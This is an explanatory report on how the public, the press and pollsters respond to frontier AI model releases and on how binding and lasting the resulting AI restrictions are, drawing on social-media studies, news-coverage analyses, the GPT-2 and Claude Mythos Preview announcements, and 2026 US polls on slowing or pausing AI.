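# Public and media responses to frontier AI releases, and how long restrictions on AI last

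## From a model release to a lasting rule: the steps and the terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies can build one. When one of them releases a new model, newspapers write about it, many people tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and campaigners, legislators and occasionally developers call for a slowdown, a pause or a ban. Sometimes a government responds by enacting a restriction. The restriction may last for decades, or a later government may repeal it within a year or two.

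The evidence on how often one of these steps leads to the next comes from polls, media studies, the legislative record since 2023 and the history of limits on older technologies. Most of it is American because most of the polls and most of the contested bills are American.

### What counts as frontier, and what counts as a release

"Frontier AI" has no agreed definition. The UK government uses a relative one, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adopts: a highly capable general-purpose model that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit use nearly the same wording, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). That paper also lists, among the competing positions, the view that "frontier AI" is just hype. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) instead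 counts a model as frontier if there is good reason to believe it could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety. It acknowledges that a binding rule would need a much more precise definition.

Legislators have mostly used computing power to make their definitions precise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers general, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one with 26 zeros). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk". Such thresholds are easy to check, but they become outdated because better algorithms lower the computing power that a dangerous model requires, as *Frontier AI Regulation* points out. *Risk thresholds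 for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using them only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A model that headlines call "frontier" can therefore fall outside a frontier law, and a law can cover a model that headlines don't describe that way.

"Release" also has several meanings. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. In a general release, anyone can use the model, perhaps for a fee. In a restricted release, the developer picks the users, such as business partners or vetted researchers. A staged release begins with a small group and widens. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), releasing in stages gives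 the developer more time to find flaws, and a flaw does less harm while few people have the model.

Staged release makes it harder to measure a public response, because a model can be announced, released to partners and released to the public on different dates, and coverage may peak at any of them. The form of access also limits what a later restriction can do. A developer can update or withdraw a model that runs only on servers under its control. Once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), an order to the developer cannot recover those copies.

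### Slower, stopped or safer

News reports tend to confuse four demands. A slowdown lowers the pace of development without halting it. A pause, or moratorium, temporarily stops the development or deployment of a class of systems, with a date or condition for ending it. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. A safety requirement lets the work continue but adds duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents.

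The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Neither result shows support for a pause. Someone who answers "too fast" might want any of the four policies, or might just be unhappy with the pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A headline writer could truthfully summarize that result as either "public wants AI slowed" or "public rejects AI ban".

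The terms "superintelligence" and "moratorium" also need care. Some proposed bans cover only superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and bills and polls define it differently. In American politics, "moratorium" often means a freeze on AI laws. The Senate was protecting the states' power to regulate AI when it voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a bill, an episode recounted in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Without that context, a reader could mistake the vote for opposition to regulating AI.

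### Six degrees of legal force

Responses also differ in whether anyone has to comply. From weakest to strongest:

1. An open letter binds nobody, including the people who sign it. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed one against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Legislators wrote it, and it still had no legal force.
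2. A company promise is a limit that a developer sets for itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises. The company that wrote the promise can rewrite it.
3. A voluntary accord puts several parties behind the same promise, as the Seoul commitments did. Breaking it costs reputation. (Promises and accords together are "voluntary commitments".)
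4. An executive or regulator's order can compel, but only within powers that existing law already grants, and a successor can usually withdraw it. Executive Order 14110, which set a federal reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, was an order of this kind.
5. A statute stays until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. SB 53 is one, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains.
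6. A treaty binds governments to one another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes AI counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inside the United States a treaty does not outrank everything else: the Constitution names treaties alongside federal statutes as supreme law, in the clause that Hunton's *Federal Preemption of State Law* quotes.

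A binding restriction is a limit that a government can enforce by law. This covers the last three, though a treaty counts only so far as governments carry it out. Legal force is separate from severity, since a statute may require only paperwork while an open letter can call for a total halt. SB 53, for example, increased the legal force of companies' voluntary commitments while leaving much of their content unchanged. Brookings describes it as an attempt to turn years of such commitments into something the public can enforce, without freezing the technology.

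A higher government's law can also override a binding law, as when federal law displaces a state AI law. This is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where the federal text states that it displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer it from the law's structure and purpose. In the year to November 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes, and the head of EPIC argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Congress does have that power, but it can choose to displace only some state laws. The House's FRONTIER Act is being rewritten so that it would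 displace only the less stringent ones, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Four tests for a claimed restriction

"Government cracks down on AI" can describe a press release or a criminal penalty, so the first question is whether the measure is binding, as defined above.

The next step is for the law to take effect. This can happen later than signing, and legislators can delay it further. Utah's Digital Choice Act requires social media services to let users move their data to rivals, and a follow-up bill in 2026 delayed its start to July 2027. Until then, a count of enacted laws would include the act as a success even though it isn't in force.

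A law in effect can still be broken or avoided. American limits on chip exports to China are binding and in force, yet Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist. Lau and colleagues also describe a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centers. Commerce moved to address it that same month. Because renting didn't break the rule, even perfect compliance would have shown little about whether the rule worked.

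The last test is durability, or persistence, which means that a restriction or a version of it remains operative a given number of years after adoption. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on giving notice. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. Whether a version of the original restriction survived depends on how much of it has to remain, and anyone who reports a survival rate has to decide how much is enough.

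### The path as a chain of probabilities

The steps from release to lasting rule can be written as a product, where the upright bar means "given":

P(lasting rule) = P(attention) × P(organised demand | attention) × P(binding act | demand) × P(survival | act)

Strictly, each term is conditional on all the steps before it. Each also draws on a different body of research with its own vocabulary.

For the attention step, political scientists use the term "focusing event", meaning a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Thomas Birkland's stricter definition, which adds that the event is relatively rare, that it inflicts or suggests harms concentrated on a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn of it almost simultaneously. An ordinary model release is sudden and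 everybody hears of it at once, but it fits this definition badly because releases are frequent and their harms are mostly diffuse or hypothetical. A serious accident or a break-in by an AI system would fit much better.

Even a true focusing event does not guarantee a change in policy. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that such events can lead interest groups to mobilise, and that groups then often try to expand the issue or contain it. School shootings capture attention but seldom change policy, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Policy resists change partly because of what Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones named policy monopolies, stable arrangements that control how an issue is defined and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy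 adoption* (2026) uses them to explain why a policy can stay unchanged while the issue is on everyone's agenda.

Salience comes between attention and action. It is how much weight people give an issue compared with other issues, whichever side they take. In *On the Salience of Political Issues*, Wlezien (2003) warns that the usual survey question, about the "most important problem" facing the country, mixes the weight a person gives an issue with the distance between what the person wants and what the person is getting. He treats an important problem as the product of the two. Someone can think AI policy is far from what they want (large distance) but never base a vote on it (small weight).

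The numbers in the following example are made up. Suppose there are 1,000 frontier releases, and that 70% of the public supports every demand for a restriction that follows one.

| Step | Invented probability | Releases remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wide attention | 0.80 | 800 |
| Organised demand, given attention | 0.40 | 320 |
| Binding act, given demand | 0.10 | 32 |
| Still operative after ten years, given the act | 0.50 | 16 |

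Sixteen releases in 1,000, or 1.6%, end in a lasting rule. The table doesn't include the 70% support because support is not a step and can only affect the result by raising the probability of one. Suppose the chance of a binding act would have been 0.05 with 40% support. The extra support then doubled the number of lasting rules from 8 to 16, but the other 984 releases still led to none. Guaranteeing attention for every release would help even less, raising the total from 16 to only 20.

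If each release independently had a 1.6% chance of producing a lasting rule, 50 releases would have about a 55% chance of producing at least one. A lasting rule could therefore be fairly likely over a decade even if any single release is unlikely to produce one. The releases are probably not independent, though. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which accumulated experience, rather than single events, tends to open a window for policy change, so later releases might be more likely than early ones to lead to a lasting rule.

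About 12% of the state AI bills introduced in 2025 were enacted (131 of 1,134), according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group. This is a real figure to compare with the invented 0.10, but it covers AI bills in general, many of which may restrict nothing, and it excludes demands that never found a sponsor. Utah's HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans, found a sponsor and cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter.

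Whether a rule survives can be affected by thermostatic opinion, the tendency of public demand for more regulation to fall after regulation increases and rise after it decreases. Wlezien (1995), *The Public as Thermostat*, treats demand for more policy as the preferred level minus the present level. If the preferred level of AI regulation is 8 on an invented scale and the present level is 2, demand is 6. A law that moves policy to 5 lowers demand to 3, although nobody has changed their mind about how much regulation they want. A drop in poll support for more regulation after a new law is therefore weak evidence that people regret the law. The drop may still leave the law with fewer active defenders, but repeal would push demand back up, so the effect on how long the law lasts could go either way. Wlezien found the pattern in American opinion on defense and social spending, and he expected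 it where policy is clear and salient to the public. AI rules are much harder to follow than an annual budget, so people may not notice a new law and adjust their demand.

The best evidence on how long rules last comes from outside AI, in a study of referendums that narrowly passed or failed. The study uses regression discontinuity, which estimates a cause's effect by comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as 50% of a vote.

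Real cases do not always follow the steps in order. An official can act before the public demands anything, as with the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. A legislature can take up a problem that the press has ignored. Each such route adds to the chance of a lasting rule, so the four-term product is a minimum for that chance.

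## How attention and tone change around a release

Attention is the first step on the way to a lasting rule, and it usually fades. The economist Anthony Downs explained why in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about American concern for the environment. He described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Pre-problem: the bad condition already exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
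2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: dramatic events make people notice, and many assume that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive or would require sacrifices from groups that benefit from the problem.
4. Gradual decline of interest: some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the solution and some get bored. Another issue is usually entering its second stage by then.
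5. Post-problem: the issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

The fifth stage differs from the first because the agencies, programs and laws that people created at the height of interest often keep operating. Downs also thought that an issue that had been through the cycle would get more attention on average than before its discovery. A legislature that acts during the second stage can therefore create a rule that outlasts public interest. If it is still drafting in the fourth stage, much of that interest has already faded.

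Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this path if it hurt a minority of people, arose from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and wasn't exciting enough to hold attention by itself. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well. The third is doubtful because companies keep releasing new models, and each release can renew the excitement. Attention to AI might therefore come in many short, overlapping cycles.

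Media attention to AI has also gone through a much slower cycle. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured AI articles as a share of everything the New York Times published from 1986 to 2016. The share fell with the start of the "AI winter" of 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It climbed steeply only from late 2009. These yearly figures are too coarse to show how coverage changes in the days after a release.

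### One burst of attention on Bluesky

Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked the reaction hour by hour on the social network Bluesky. They found users through "starter packs", lists of accounts that members put together for others to follow. They sorted the packs into 17 groups. Eleven were academic disciplines, and the other six were AI researchers, artists who use AI, artists who reject it, activists for AI, activists against it, and a general AI group. For each group, they recorded who followed whom and collected posts from January 2025 to August 2026.

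Their main case is DeepSeek R1, a model from a Chinese company that anyone could download. To analyse it they borrowed the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model from epidemiology. A "susceptible" user hasn't posted about DeepSeek yet, an "infected" user has done so in the last 24 hours, and a "recovered" user has stopped. For each user i, the quantities S, I and R are the probabilities of being in each state, and they change as follows:

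dS/dt = −βSe − μS

dI/dt = βSe + μS − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here e is the expected number of accounts the user follows that are currently posting about DeepSeek, and β is how much each of those accounts adds to the user's rate of starting to post. The rate μ covers people who start posting for reasons outside the follow network, such as a news story, and γ is the rate at which active users stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone follows five active accounts, β is 0.002 per hour and μ is 0.005 per hour. That person starts posting at a rate of 5 × 0.002 + 0.005 = 0.015 per hour, and two-thirds of that rate comes from the network.

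A total count of posts can't separate direct responses to the event from posting that spreads through the follow network. The researchers therefore looked at users who followed nobody currently posting about DeepSeek. The follow network can't explain why these users start posting, so the rate at which they start on the day of the event measures the direct response. The researchers divided this rate by the rate in a quiet period. They took μ and γ from the data, then chose the β that best fitted the rest of the activity.

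The model summarises the spread between users as R₀ = (β/γ) × λ, where λ measures how strongly the structure of the follow network amplifies activity. If R₀ is above 1, posting that starts in the network can grow at first, but if it is below 1, posting dies out unless outside news keeps prompting more.

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, but Huynh and colleagues dated the event to January 27. By that day, the DeepSeek app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia had lost roughly $590 billion in market value in one day. The groups closest to AI showed a small rise after the release. Most of the others stayed flat for the whole week, so they reacted to the market crash and the news about it rather than to the release.

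The results for seven of the groups were:

| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Direct response, relative to a quiet period | R₀ at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists for AI | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Activists against AI | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| AI researchers | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
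| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

Groups that reacted strongly to the news didn't always spread it widely. Activists for and against AI reacted almost equally, but the supporters passed the news around more, and their activity peaked 2.9 days after the event, compared with 1.4 days for the opponents. The 505-fold jump in sociologists' posting about DeepSeek is also easy to misread, because they had hardly mentioned it before and only 2.7% of them posted about it even after the jump.

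These estimates have no error ranges, and starter packs favour prominent accounts. The model also counts people who return to the topic as new participants, which made it overestimate the number of participants in the general AI group by a factor of 2.39. This double counting may inflate β, possibly by different amounts in different groups, so some of the gap between 1.81 and 1.08 could come from the method. The broader finding, that groups of similar visible size can respond for different reasons, depends less on any single estimate.

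### How fast the burst fades, and when it doesn't

The exit rate γ determines how quickly a burst fades once nobody new joins. The second equation then reduces to dI/dt = −γI, and the number of active users after t hours is the starting number times e^(−γt). Huynh and colleagues don't publish the exit rates they estimated, but under their 24-hour rule, γ would be 1/24 per hour if every user posted exactly once. The table compares that rate with a slower one, for a group whose members keep posting and stay active three times as long. Both groups start with an invented 200 active users.

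| Time since the last newcomer | Still active, γ = 1/24 | Still active, γ = 1/72 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 |
| 1 day | 74 | 143 |
| 3 days | 10 | 74 |
| 7 days | fewer than 1 | 19 |

At the faster rate, the burst halves about every 17 hours. Spread between users slows the decline. While most of the group has yet to post, activity shrinks at a rate of roughly γ × (1 − R₀). With an R₀ of 0.75, it would halve every 67 hours, and the burst would still be mostly over before a legislative committee could schedule a hearing.

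Weekly posts about four of five model families spiked around events and then fell back. DeepSeek had the highest peak, then dropped to a low, flat level. ChatGPT's largest spike came with GPT-5, while Gemini rose only modestly for Gemini 3. Grok spiked at the release of Grok 4 and again during a scandal over child sexual abuse material, so events other than releases can also cause spikes.

Posts about Claude instead rose in early 2026 and settled at a higher level. Two later events, a backlash over military use of Claude and the release of Fable 5 (the model that officials later suspended), added spikes. Neither can explain the rise, which began before both. The plateau could come from growing everyday use of Claude or from lasting worry about it, and a count of posts that contain the word "Claude" can't distinguish the two. The SIR model doesn't help here either, because its recovered users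 never return to the topic. Downs's fifth stage, in which an issue gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery, describes Claude's path better than DeepSeek's.

Search data have the same limitation. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, plot Google searches and find a surge immediately after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They describe the increase over the year before as "several orders of magnitude". That is hard to confirm from an index that runs only from 0 to 100, but the jump is clear. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, seem at first to contradict this. They combined American searches for 20 AI terms from 2014 to 2023 into a single index and looked for a break around four AI milestones of 2022. ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of the 12 months they tested, while February, which they had included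 only as a control, ranked first.

However, they were testing for a change in the relationship between AI patents and searches, and searches can jump hugely without a clear break in that relationship. Their index had a correlation of 0.57 with Pew surveys of how much people had heard about AI, but this is very weak support because it comes from only three points in time. They also acknowledge that searches measure attention and not attitudes. Someone who searches for "AI regulation" may want more of it, want less of it, or just need information about it.

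### What Reddit users complain about

The largest record of tone comes from Reddit. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 in 20 forums about AI products. They used a language model to label the posts that named a single system. The model labelled 38% of these as negative towards the system, 20% as positive and 42% as neutral.

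In a check on 150 posts, the language model labelled fewer posts as neutral than human readers did. It marked 51 as negative and 34 as positive, while a majority of the readers marked 42 as negative and 26 as positive. The reported percentages of negative and positive posts are therefore probably both somewhat high, although negative posts would still outnumber positive ones.

To see what a release changes, the researchers compared equal periods before and after it: 25 days for DeepSeek, 46 for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic. Three of the largest shifts, in percentage points, were:

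| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |

The DeepSeek figure is based on only 119 earlier posts, mostly written by different people from those who posted afterwards. Tone can shift because different people are posting, even if nobody has changed their mind. GPT-5 is stronger evidence because thousands of people were already posting about OpenAI's models.

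These three are also extreme cases. Of the 35 releases in the study, only 17 came with a statistically significant shift. Some of the other 18 had too few earlier posts to show one, but Grok 4 had plenty and its tone barely moved. The bad mood after GPT-5 partly eased when OpenAI released GPT-5.1, as the share of negative posts fell by 4.3 points. Over the longer run, the share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the share for Anthropic fell from 49% to 27% over two years.

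Most of the complaints concerned the product. DeepSeek couldn't meet the demand for R1, so new users ran into errors and downtime. Others objected that R1 refused or deleted answers on politically sensitive subjects, though many admired its performance for the price. Claude 4 did well largely because Anthropic made its programming tool, Claude Code, generally available with it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o, and users complained that this broke their writing and coding routines, while some had lost what they regarded as a companion.

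Few of these people were asking for AI to be restricted. People angry about usage limits, outages or the loss of GPT-4o want access to a model, and people who complain about refusals are objecting to a restriction. Rahimzadeh and colleagues did find ethics and bias among the themes, but the increases they describe after releases mostly concern missing features, reliability, price and coding. It would therefore be a mistake to read the 38% as support for a slowdown, which is the opposite of what many of the writers wanted.

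Forum users also differ from the public. Posts in r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI make up 68% of the collection, and people who join a forum about a chatbot tend to use it. Rahimzadeh and colleagues expect them to be more technical than average and quicker to adopt new tools. People who avoid AI, or who fear losing a call center job to it, have little reason to post there. The Bluesky study did include opponents of AI, and 16% of the activists among them posted about DeepSeek, compared with 1.2% of the artists. Posts from either platform can't replace a poll of a representative sample.

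### Alarm in one press study, optimism in another

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold (they report a tenfold rise in their abstract). They used software to label each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings tripled as a share of all labels.

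Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. Before the launch, one judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences and the other in 31%. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. References to unexplained "AI risks" roughly doubled.

About four-fifths of the growth in danger coverage came from the press writing more about AI in general, and the rest from a rise in the share of articles with a danger label. Based on the monthly averages and percentages, about 300 articles had that label before the launch and about 2,260 had it after. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 1,900 after the launch.

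*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a much more positive tone. The study covered 24,827 English-language articles about large language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. It classified 66% as neutral and 28% as positive, leaving about 6% negative.

The sample explains part of the difference. Xian and colleagues included PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' announcements and supplied 3,076 articles, about 12% of the total. But press releases can't account for all of the optimism, because even if every one were positive, they would make up less than half of the positive articles.

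The studies differ more in what they measure. Xian and colleagues used a sentiment classifier trained on tweets, which picks up emotional language. It could easily class a sober report of a regulator's warning about AI fraud as neutral, while Ryazanov and colleagues would add the same report to their danger count. Ryazanov and colleagues also measure a change around a launch, whereas Xian and colleagues mostly measure an overall level, so both can be right if coverage becomes more worried but stays neutral or cheerful on the whole. Even after the launch, more than half of the articles in Ryazanov and colleagues' data had no danger label.

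Tone also depended on the subject and the outlet. In the Xian study, articles about business and new products were the most positive, while those about regulation and security ranged from neutral to negative. American national newspapers were less positive than local and specialised outlets. Articles about companies' technology peaked in February 2023, just after Google introduced Bard and Microsoft relaunched Bing. Articles about regulation and security peaked in the week of May 7, after the White House met with technology executives. This more critical coverage came months after ChatGPT's release, and the White House meeting may have helped draw attention to these issues.

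AI coverage has also long been mostly optimistic. Fast and Horvitz paid people to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs from the New York Times and found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over 30 years. Even so, the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years they studied. Such fears were still rare, with 231 mentions in the entire collection.

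### Different outlets, different dangers

"Risk coverage" can refer to quite different risks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) started with 31,252 freely accessible articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. After filtering out press-release sites, they used a language model to find 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories.

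Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse of AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones, the lowest share among the six countries. About a fifth of the American articles covered failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems, the category that contains most of the catastrophic scenarios.

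Within the United States, the outlet's politics mattered:

| Harm reported | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |

The numbers understate the disagreement because the same category could contain opposite complaints. Under misuse, right-leaning outlets wrote about governments and companies using AI to push a left-wing agenda, while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right content. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives, and left-leaning outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of color. On the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets emphasised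 unreliable systems and weak safeguards.

Readers of both kinds of outlet might tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and needs rules, but they would often want different rules, and one group might fear a rule that satisfied the other. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so the percentages describe free news sites and may not hold for the major subscription newspapers.

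### Warnings as publicity: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Some of the alarm in the press comes from the companies themselves. When a developer announces that its own model is dangerous, critics often reply that the warning is advertising. They mean both that the warning brings the company attention or customers and that it exaggerates the danger. An accurate warning can also bring attention or customers, so only evidence about the model can settle whether the danger is exaggerated.

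The best-known early case is GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user gave it, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full version because people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a much smaller version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

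Many headlines described OpenAI's model as too dangerous to release. Several researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post about the episode *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019).

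Withholding GPT-2 probably prevented very little. Two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full-size model in August 2019, and in November OpenAI itself reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of the harm OpenAI feared, but the worry was less foolish than it looked at the time. Ryazanov and colleagues found that several years later, after ChatGPT, fraud and cheating with generated text became a large part of what newspapers reported as AI's dangers.

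Anthropic made a comparable announcement in April 2026. It reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It declined to offer the model to the general public and instead gave selected companies and other organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had worked at OpenAI in 2019 and co-authored the GPT-2 paper.

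The objections were familiar too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the announcement "fear-based marketing", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, called it overblown. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and had reasons to play down its model. Anthropic was seeking business from the kind of large companies that got early access.

This time outsiders could check much of the claim within weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, but added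 that an elite human researcher could have found any of them.

The critics were right to question how exclusive the ability was. AISLE, a security company, gave much smaller, freely available models the relevant pieces of code and reported that they spotted some of the same flaws. That is easier than searching an entire program without knowing where to look, but it suggests that keeping one model private would give defenders less time than the announcement implied. The evidence for a dangerous capability was still far stronger than it had been for GPT-2 in 2019. An official who remembered that episode had some reason to discount Anthropic's warning on the day it appeared, but much less once the outside tests were published.

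## What polls find when they ask about slowing, pausing or banning AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but the share who want to stop it, even temporarily, depends heavily on the question. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported on September 10 that about two-thirds of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI. Less than three weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated.

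Three other American polls from the same month asked different questions. The AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times asked about the pace of AI development, and CBS News asked about slowing and stopping it. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

| Poll | Timing in 2026 | Respondents | Result |
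|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill | Reported September 10 | US voters | 68% support a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | Americans | Slow AI development but don't stop it |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the present pace, 5% speed up |
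| Bryson Gillette | End of September | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI |

The 68% is the hardest of these to interpret because the bill combines two policies. Voters might support it if they want only a pause, or if they want to ban superintelligence but let ordinary AI development continue. The 58% is about companies' plans to build superintelligent AI, which Bryson Gillette defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Someone can dislike those plans without wanting a law against them.

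### Slowing down beats stopping

Quinnipiac's question is the most useful of the five because people had to choose between policies. The Egyptian news site El Balad published the shares for all four options. Slowing and stopping together drew 77%, which Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) rounded to nearly eight in ten who favored "slowing or stopping". But about three in five of that group chose slowing. The "stop" option is a pause and not a ban, though its wording didn't specify who would evaluate the systems or what would count as safe.

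Among respondents, 5% would speed up, 14% would keep the present pace, 47% would slow down and 30% would stop. If respondents are ranked by the speed they prefer, the median one wants to slow down. If people always prefer the options closest to their own, slowing down would beat stopping by 66% to 30% in a head-to-head vote, and would beat keeping the present pace by 77% to 19%.

A vote between stopping and the present pace is harder to predict. The 47% would have to choose between two options they like less, and stopping would win a majority if slightly under half of them chose it. A yes-or-no question about a pause forces almost the same choice, because it doesn't offer a slowdown.

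This could explain a much higher figure from a year earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that Bryson Gillette also carried out, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. To get from Quinnipiac's 30% to 64%, about 34 points of the 47% who favored slowing down would have to choose a pause instead. That is a lot, but many respondents in the 2025 survey clearly accepted policies other than a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also reported that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Since the two figures add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents must have supported both.

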